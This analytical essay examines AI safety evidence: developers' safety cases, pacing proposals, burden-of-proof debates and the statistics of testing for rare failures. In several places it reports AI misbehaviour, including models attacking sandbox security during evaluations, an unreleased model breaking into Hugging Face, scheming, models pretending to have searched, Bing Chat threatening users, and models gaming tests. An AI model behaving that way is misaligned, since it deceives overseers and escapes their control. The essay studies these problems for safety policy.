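A company can also make a reasoned case earlier, before it has a finished model to sell. OpenAI's guidelines on safety documentation for training runs, published on September 28, 2026, are based on this idea. OpenAI said it was working to turn them into a settled framework.

The procedure is demanding, even though OpenAI treats a full safety case as only an aspiration. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation has to cover how the run trains the model to behave and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one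 of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the argument, the company has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissent report may be the best part of the guidelines. A team that has spent months preparing a training run will tend to see the strengths of its own argument, and under the guidelines, someone else has to look for the weaknesses. But two honest reviewers could follow every step and still disagree about whether a 1% chance of serious trouble was too high.

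On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that, according to Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Giving up a major product, even temporarily, is better evidence that the company has real standards than a written policy would be. But OpenAI does not appear to have published those standards. The *Preparedness Framework* sets no maximum rate for deception or for exceeding instructions.

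Outsiders can get some idea of the standards from what OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra, which it did release. In one test, agents faced very hard hacking tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

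Most of these are comparisons with the previous model, and "half as many" could mean one in ten tasks or one in ten thousand. GPT-6.1 may have done worse than GPT-6 on the same tests or failed a fixed standard, or the reviewers may have been uneasy about the evidence as a whole. Without knowing which, nobody outside OpenAI can predict whether a similar model would pass next year, or notice if the company lowered its standard.

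### Proposals for a shared pace

If competition stops a company from demanding more evidence, the obvious solution is for all the companies to demand it together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) reported that the leading developers had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. In November, leaders of both companies published proposals.

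In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with the same kind of access as an employee. Anthropic committed to hosting them without waiting for a law, and they have begun work.

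This would improve the evidence more than anything in the February policy, because someone with an employee's access can look at the tests that a company left out of its report. Amodei calls his proposal an early outline, and none of its five principles sets a standard of proof. A law built on them would still need to define what an evaluator has to find before a company may go ahead. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping and reverses the company's earlier presumption.

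In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on the limits, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

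OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is more practical than most dangerous-capability tests because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on expert graders. But it only helps decide when to demand evidence, not whether the evidence is good enough, and a small improvement in prediction might bring a large increase in some dangerous skill or none at all.

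The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, points out that it specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass that check. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a rule that everyone has to demonstrate safeguards would at least put the burden of proof on the developer and remove the excuse that a rival has none. But the companies' own frameworks already fail to define "sufficient", and if five companies agreed to use the word, they could still end up with five different standards.

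### Who judges the argument

In most of these arrangements, the developer writes the argument and also decides whether it is convincing. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as grading its own homework. The company has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is exceptionally capable and the company has removed a significant amount from the published report. When it adopted the policy, none of its models met those conditions, though it was already running trial reviews. Anthropic argues that few organisations could carry out such reviews yet. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create these organisations by committing to use them, and that it could easily require board approval for any release above a certain capability level.

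OpenAI's vetoes make it harder to start a training run than a majority vote would. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw, independently of one another, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But the reviewers read the same documents, work for the same company and want it to succeed, so when one is wrong, the others probably will be too. The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the argument and open it to internal oversight bodies, such as the company's safety and security committee. The auditors and oversight bodies may be less likely to share the reviewers' mistakes, though the report mentions a veto only for the senior leaders.

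AI models are also starting to do some of this work. With version 3.0, Anthropic announced a goal of keeping central records of its critical development work and having AI search them for signs of trouble. It therefore matters whether models look for evidence of danger when they have a choice.

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested this with an experiment called SAFE. Four models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system, such as a medical or fraud-detection tool. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Tafveez varied how likely the inspection was to reveal a problem, how bad the problem might be, how many points were deducted for inspecting, and how the prompt presented the evidence. Each model faced each of the resulting 900 scenarios five times.

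Claude Opus 4.8 inspected 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. All four inspected more as the possible harm grew. o3's inspection rate rose from 15% when the likely problem was trivial to 89% when it was severe. The probability of a problem had much less effect. When it rose from 10% to 70%, o3's rate went from 40% to 53%, and the largest change for any model was 21 percentage points.

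Given the stated payoffs, the probability of a problem should have mattered a great deal. If an undetected problem always leads to failure, inspecting is worth 150 points times the chance of a problem, or 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. A model that followed the payoffs would therefore use an inspection that took 30 or 60 points when the chance was 70%, but not when it was 10%. The trivial problems were harmless documentation errors that wouldn't cause a failure, so the effect of probability should be somewhat smaller across the whole experiment. The penalty for failure was 150 points however severe the problem. The models were responding more to the description of the harm than to the numbers, although nearly all of their explanations used the language of expected value.

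They were also easily deterred from inspecting. In a smaller set of scenarios, every model always inspected when there was no penalty for doing so. With a 60-point penalty, the rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 18% for o3. Presentation also affected decisions in close cases. Tafveez took scenarios in which a model had declined to search scattered records and told it instead that a named report might exist. The model reversed its decision in 48% to 80% of them.

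A reviewer with these habits would search hard for problems that sound terrible, neglect likely ones that sound mild, and search less when searching is expensive. The experiment is a limited guide to real reviews because the models made a single decision in an artificial setting. The most severe problem also involved bias against a protected group, so it differed from the others in kind as well as severity. Tafveez didn't test people on the scenarios, so it is unclear whether a committee of executives would do any better.

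## The dispute over who must prove what

When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the decision to release it depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, it can't release it, but if a regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous, the release goes ahead. Criminal courts acquit when the evidence is inconclusive, because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. People who write about AI disagree about whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a safe one.

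### The case for making developers prove safety

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that a developer should estimate the total risk its work poses to society and stop if that risk outweighs the expected benefits. They wrote the essay for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI extremely dangerous. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025, and concluded that none had a process for making this estimate.

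None of the five frameworks gave a figure for the risk its developer would accept after adding safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with a rule that it could keep developing a model it still rated "high" risk. The frameworks also treated test results as an upper limit on a model's ability. Google DeepMind, for example, promised safeguards for models "reaching" a dangerous level of ability. Collman and colleagues point out that it should have written "assessed as reaching", because its tests might miss the ability.

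Their most distinctive complaint is that the frameworks did little about dangers nobody has thought of. Meta, for instance, considered a catastrophe only if it could identify a causal path to it and simulate a scenario along that path. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for the ones you can't detect yet.

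Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any single threat that posed a substantial risk. This is better, but many small risks can add up. If Anthropic overlooks 50 independent threats that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5%.

Collman and colleagues want numbers even for unknown threats, where any number is a guess. They argue that 20%, 2% and 0.2% chances of disaster call for different actions. The decision rule supports them. If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as a safe release would do good, the limit is about 1%, so a developer should release at 0.2% but not at 2% or 20%. A guess can be wrong by a factor of four and still lead to the right decision. They also object that Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well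 enough. They argue that Anthropic could justify the omission by claiming that the risk is below some percentage, but not by citing its lack of understanding.

One objection to requiring proof of safety is that it would amount to a ban, because nobody can prove that there are no unknown dangers. Collman and colleagues largely accept this for the most advanced systems. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and they don't expect the companies to find adequate safeguards. But their argument for publishing risk estimates doesn't depend on that belief, since a company that thinks the risk is one in a million can say so and explain why.

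### The case for making critics prove danger

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, put the burden of proof on those who want restrictive laws. They wrote during the argument over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They argued that if governments want "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard", but they didn't define either phrase. Their reason was that a law passed without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good.

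There are good reasons for this position. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and if that were enough to stop a technology, almost every technology would be stopped. The numbers that Collman and colleagues ask for may also be worthless. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to check the estimate against. (Narayanan also signed the 2024 article.) And without a new law, existing laws would still cover fraud, hacking and murder.

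The best argument concerns the benefits people lose through delay, which are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an undiscovered drug would have saved. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year. Delaying it by six months would mean 50,000 more deaths. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by at least half a percentage point. Anyone who proposes the delay should be able to explain how six months would reduce the risk that much.

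But the answer depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If it would kill all eight billion people, the delay only has to cut its probability by about one in 160,000. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar distinction, telling Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). But he said OpenAI still rejects extreme risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI systems (Kanchwala, *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits*). Accepting some harm is therefore a reasonable position on fraud or bad advice, but it doesn't settle what a company has to prove about extinction.

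The two camps are also partly talking about different decisions. Collman and colleagues mainly want companies to justify their own actions, while Bommasani and colleagues want governments to justify coercion. Someone could consistently hold that a company needs good evidence of safety before it releases a model and that a government needs good evidence of danger before it forbids the release. The two views conflict when a company releases a model without a convincing case that it is safe and the government has to decide whether to intervene.

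### How a demand for evidence can prevent it

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply to the second view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but they object that the companies control much of the evidence about AI, so a government that waits for it may wait a long time.

One example from Casper and colleagues is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft launched in 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies can also have legal reasons to stay silent. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. If regulators can act only on proof of danger, and written warnings can lose a company a court case, the company is safer if it doesn't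 look for dangers in its own products.

Some evidence arrives too late. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. In the 1960s, opponents of tobacco regulation told the US Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence".

The comparison with tobacco is a reason to question motives, but it doesn't show that today's calls for evidence are wrong, since people with nothing to sell can also think a law premature. Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument when they distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a type of release. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, commission outside risk assessments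 or report serious incidents. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence and burden developers much less than a ban would.

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, and Bommasani and colleagues object that no solid evidence supports the thresholds chosen. That would be a serious flaw in a law that banned models above the threshold, but if the law only requires developers to register them, a badly chosen threshold means some companies fill in unnecessary forms.

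Lawyers distinguish between a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade the court. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would impose the first duty on AI developers but leave open who has the second. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of these measures fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

By 2025 the camps had moved closer together. All seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article joined three others in urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that they want governments to help experts reach a consensus, including about what remains uncertain. *The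 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a broad definition of evidence that includes modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as harms that have already happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) also calls for frontier developers to generate evidence through reporting.

There is now wide support for making developers produce evidence. But collecting it takes time, and reporting rules don't determine whether a company may release its next model in the meantime.

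### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't favor either acting early or waiting. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including Bommasani and Casper, who were in its writing group. Nominees from over 30 countries advised.

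The dilemma is worst for dangers that may come with future AI abilities, because researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess them. There is now robust evidence about harms from AI-generated media and about weaknesses in computer security. A single standard of proof would therefore favour action on these familiar harms and inaction on unprecedented ones, even if those were much worse.

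The report shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It came out in February 2026, drew on work published before December 2025, and concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. By August, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. That fell well short of the scenario in the report, but a government relying on the February assessment would have had no warning of it.

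One way to act under the dilemma is to agree in advance on what to do if certain evidence appears. Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that matches possible developments to policy responses, so that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on how to respond. Anthropic tried something similar with its capability thresholds, but its models came close to them without clearly crossing them. Such an agreement therefore also needs a rule for ambiguous results, which again raises the question of who has the burden of proof.

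### Greenblatt's forecast and his recommendation

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took an intermediate position around the start of 2025. He considered "high-assurance safety cases", which are auditable arguments that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. He suggested a rough standard of less than 0.25% total risk over the company's lifetime.

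His forecast concerned AI that could outperform top human experts at almost all work done on a computer. If companies built it within four years, he thought they had less than a 20% chance of producing such a case for it. They would probably need security that could withstand the best state hackers, which he doubted any company could achieve in time. They would also have to deal with scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own.

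Greenblatt's figures for scheming show how hard this would be. Even with very favourable evidence, which he thought unlikely, he could imagine his estimate of the chance of scheming falling only to about 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12. That might come from showing that monitoring and restrictions would stop even a scheming AI from doing harm. Greenblatt thought there was a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold improvement this way without becoming uncompetitive.

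He also predicted that no company would pause on its own merely because it couldn't make the case, since the pause might last for years and the company would lose its place at the frontier.

Greenblatt thought that a company notably more responsible than its rivals probably shouldn't hold back alone, because it could use its powerful AI to reduce the risks the others create. He didn't think this made the risk acceptable in itself. He also thought strong coordination between companies was unlikely but could be very useful.

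Someone can accept the forecast but reject the recommendation. Collman and colleagues would probably agree that no company can prove such a system safe, but would conclude that no company should build it. The recommendation depends on further assumptions, including that the company is more responsible, that its AI will help with safety, and that its restraint wouldn't lead others to slow down.

Events since then mostly support Greenblatt's forecast of how companies would behave. OpenAI delayed Astra by weeks rather than years, and Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back until it had built stronger safeguards, for reasons much like his. But he was too pessimistic about coordination. He wrote that companies showed almost no public interest in it, yet by November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing ways to pace development together. If those proposals succeed, the argument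 against one company holding back alone will matter much less.

### How the same tests can justify opposite decisions

Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results. Suppose a new model's test results are 20 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Four people accept this, but they differ on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the tests, or on how bad releasing a dangerous model would be compared with B, the gain from releasing a safe one.

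| Person | Chance of danger before the tests | Loss if the model is dangerous | Chance of danger after the tests | Highest acceptable chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 100B | 0.1% | 1% | Release |
| Ben | 50% | 100B | 4.8% | 1% | Hold back |
| Carla | 10% | 50B | 0.6% | 2% | Release |
| Dev | 10% | 1,000B | 0.6% | 0.1% | Hold back |

Ana and Ben differ only in their prior probability of catastrophe. With these tests and a loss of 100B, a person should release the model if their prior was below about 17% and hold it back otherwise. The evidence has moved Ben from 50% to about 5%, but it would have to be five times as strong for him to reach the limit for release. The MIRI critics are closer to Ben than to Ana, at least about superintelligence.

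Carla and Dev agree about the probability but not about how far the harm can be reversed. Carla thinks the company could notice the trouble and withdraw the model, while Dev expects the damage to be permanent. Each may be right about a different release, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Collman and colleagues observe that mass-produced cars were around for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt. A terrible number of people died, but society could survive the mistake, they note, because car crashes don't end civilisation.

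Opponents of regulation can make a similar argument about restrictions, because a bad law may last for decades, though a two-week pause is much easier to reverse. Delaying a model usually just postpones its benefits, but people who die in the meantime never receive them. Greenblatt took such deaths into account when he set his standard at 0.25% instead of closer to zero.

All four might do better to wait and test again. Let p be the chance of danger after the first tests, and c the benefit lost by waiting. Suppose a further test would pass every safe model and catch a fraction q of dangerous ones. Waiting then beats releasing now if

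p × q × L > (1 − p) × c.

The left side is the expected harm that the extra test would prevent, and the right side is the expected benefit lost to the delay. Carla's figures are p = 0.55% (before rounding) and L = 50B. If waiting would lose a tenth of the benefit, she should wait if the new test would catch more than about 36% of dangerous models. Otherwise she should release now. So two people could share all of Carla's figures and still disagree because one expects better evidence next year and the other doesn't.

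There are reasons for both expectations. Researchers may develop better tests, and cautious use of a model can reveal problems that no laboratory would find. But Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If models improve faster than tests, q will fall the longer everyone waits.

Someone who expects little from further testing has less reason to wait for it, but may still have reason not to release the model. For Carla, a test that catches only 10% of dangerous models isn't worth the delay, so she should release without it. Dev thinks the loss would be 20 times as large, so he should hold the model back even if it passes the same test. For him, a pass could justify release only if the test caught more than about 80% of dangerous models.

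## How many tests it takes to show that a failure is rare

Another round of testing is worth waiting for only if it would catch enough dangerous models, which depends partly on how many tests it contains. The easiest case to work out is when a developer runs a model many times and sees no failures. A failure might be a reply with instructions for a weapon, or an agent deleting files its user wanted to keep.

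Suppose the model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each test is an independent random draw from those uses. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To be confident at level 1 − α that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough tests to push that chance down to α:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(α) / p.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p tests. Conversely, n tests without a failure show that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

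| Failure rate to stay below | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Clean tests needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

The rule also helps interpret other people's results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in one of its tests. That means the attack rate is below 3% if the test had 100 independent runs, and below 0.03% if it had 10,000.

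Cutting the tolerated rate tenfold takes ten times as many tests, but going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about half as many again. The same is true of likelihood ratios. A perfectly safe model passes every test, so ln(R)/p clean tests favour it over a model that fails at rate p by a ratio of R. A ratio of 20 takes 3/p tests, and the ratio of 111 that a release needed when the possible loss was 1,000 times the gain takes only 4.7/p. Higher stakes are therefore cheap to meet if they only call for more confidence, and expensive if they call for a lower failure rate. (This kind of confidence covers only bad luck in the draw. More tests of the same type do nothing about the chance that the tests are unlike real use.)

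A model whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit p still has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 3/p tests, and so of missing this standard. One failure in n tests raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a tester can plan for 4.7/p tests and allow one failure. But testers should not keep running new batches until one has no failures, because a model exactly at the limit passes 5% of batches and is more likely than not to pass at least one of 14.

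### From test runs to daily use

Three million tests without a failure would be a very large safety evaluation, but they would only show that the failure rate is below one in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, a failure rate just under one in a million still allows about 1,000 failures a day. That volume of use is realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people already query language models billions of times a day.

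If people use a system a billion times a day, showing with 95% confidence that it will fail less than once a day on average would take about three billion tests without a failure, or three days' worth of use. At any scale, that level of confidence requires a developer to test about three times as much use as its claim covers.

A thousand failures a day might be tolerable if they are rude replies, but not if they are usable weapon recipes. Tests that need human participants become impractical much sooner than automated ones. Under the risk limit in the earlier example, a model could raise an attack's chance of success by at most one in 20,000. Showing that attacks with the model succeed less often than that would take 60,000 attempts without a success, whereas Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 used groups of eight to ten people.

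### Limits that safety engineers met first

The same arithmetic applies to airliner software. To show by testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish failure rates this low.

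They also examined a popular way round the problem, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But showing that the versions fail independently takes about as much testing as showing that the pair is reliable, and experiments had found that separate teams often make the same mistakes. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several AI safety checks is also assuming that the checks fail independently.

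Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and an observer knew almost nothing about its reliability beforehand, the observer should give it about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year without failure therefore supports only about 50% confidence in a second such year. An observer who wants to be far more confident needs other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support claims of failure rates as low as one in a billion.

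*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compares self-driving cars with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

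Language models are easier to test than self-driving cars in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a test may take only seconds. A large company can afford three million tests if each is a short conversation. But changes to a model can make old results less relevant, and agents that work for hours at a time bring back some of the difficulty of testing self-driving cars, because each test takes longer.

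### Why 1,000 tests can be worth 182

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but test writers rarely write independent tests. They write one scenario and change the names, or ask ten questions about the same document. If the model handles one of the ten well, it will probably handle the others well too.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of items in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two items from the same group. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always come out the same. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives a rough number of independent tests that would be equally informative. For 1,000 items in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, that is

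1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182.

If all 1,000 tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6%, compared with 0.3% if the tests were independent. Doubling the number of variants in each group would make the set equivalent to only 190 independent tests, so a tester with time for 1,000 more items would learn more by writing new scenarios.

The value of ρ varies widely in practice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two public benchmarks. On school mathematics problems made from templates, ρ was about 0.74, so by the formula 100 problems from ten templates were worth only about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% error bars on such a test contained the true score only 51% of the time. On programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.03 for a typical system, and 40 tasks from two projects were worth about 26 tasks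 chosen at random.

A safety test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because its results are all the same, so the tester has to take the figure from somewhere else. Qiu shows that this can work. On the programming benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted, usually to within a few percent, how much precision a test of a typical new system would lose by concentrating on two or more projects. The prediction was less reliable for individual systems. It also concerned average scores on tasks that models often fail, so rare safety failures may not cluster in the same way.

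### Error bars that shrink to nothing

Until recently, developers seldom published error bars with their test scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged them to start and set out the standard method. For a pass rate s on n independent questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s. The paper also recommended a correction for related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions.

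This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. It fails when a model passes all its tests, which is when safety testers most need it. In that case s is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the formula implies complete certainty even after three tests. The correction for related questions is also zero, so it doesn't help.

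Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often the usual error bars are wrong by simulating tens of thousands of small evaluations with known answers. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true pass rate about 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior over possible pass rates. After 100 clean tests, the Wilson interval puts the failure rate between 0 and 3.7%. (This is a little above the 3% from the rule of three because the interval also allows for errors in the other direction.)

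### Graders and unrepresentative tests

A person or, more often, another AI model has to decide whether each response is a failure. If the grader misses a third of failures, the 1,000 grouped tests in the example support a bound of about 2.5% instead of 1.6%. That correction assumes the grader misses failures at random. If it never recognises one type of failure, such as a well-disguised lie, running more tests won't reveal it.

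False alarms also matter when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one good response in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms in a million tests. If the true failure rate is one in a million, those tests will include only about one real failure, so people have to check the flagged cases by hand.

Tests can also contain the wrong mixture of tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Testers looking for faults choose hard and suspicious cases. To estimate a failure rate, they have to sample tasks in the proportions users will bring them, or reweight the results to match.

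A team that counts the faults it has fixed could look very productive and hardly improve reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

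The failure rate also differs from user to user. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses overall, but only on questions about chemistry, which make up one use in 1,000. Chemists then see a failure once in every 1,000 chemistry questions. An attacker who picks the worst possible input can cause failures far more often than the average rate.

In the running example, suppose that the requests on which the model fails are five times as common in real use as in the tests. The bound then rises from 2.5% to about 12%. Grouping, grading and an unrepresentative mix of requests have together raised it fortyfold from the 0.3% that 1,000 clean tests appeared to support. The figures are invented, but all three problems are common.

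### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests representative is to use real requests from users. Researchers at OpenAI do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts how often the new model misbehaves.

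Replaying conversations also makes it harder for the model to notice that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

After release, the company can compare its forecasts with what happened, which few safety evaluations allow. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Forecast rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have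 searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

Unusually, they also stated before looking at the results how rare a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be to escape an audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations after release. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. With about 700,000 replies and 95% confidence, the threshold was 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. The rule of three would have given one in 233,000, but that figure is for a single known failure that the grader never misses.

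The audit found nothing new, but a behaviour just below the detectable rate could still happen more than 28,000 times in a billion replies. The sample also left out business customers and coding agents, where mistakes may do more damage. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

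### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

If a developer can't run enough tests to see a failure, it may still learn from questions that came close to causing one. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe reply today might get a dangerous one in the next thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability of a dangerous reply to each question in a test set. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set.

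The method uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let p be the chance that the worst of n questions produces a dangerous reply. The method assumes that −ln(p) shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose the chance is one in 10,000 for the worst of 100 questions and one in 1,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln(p) has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter at each of the next two steps, the chance rises to about one in 180 for the worst of 10,000 questions and about one in 49 for the worst of 100,000.

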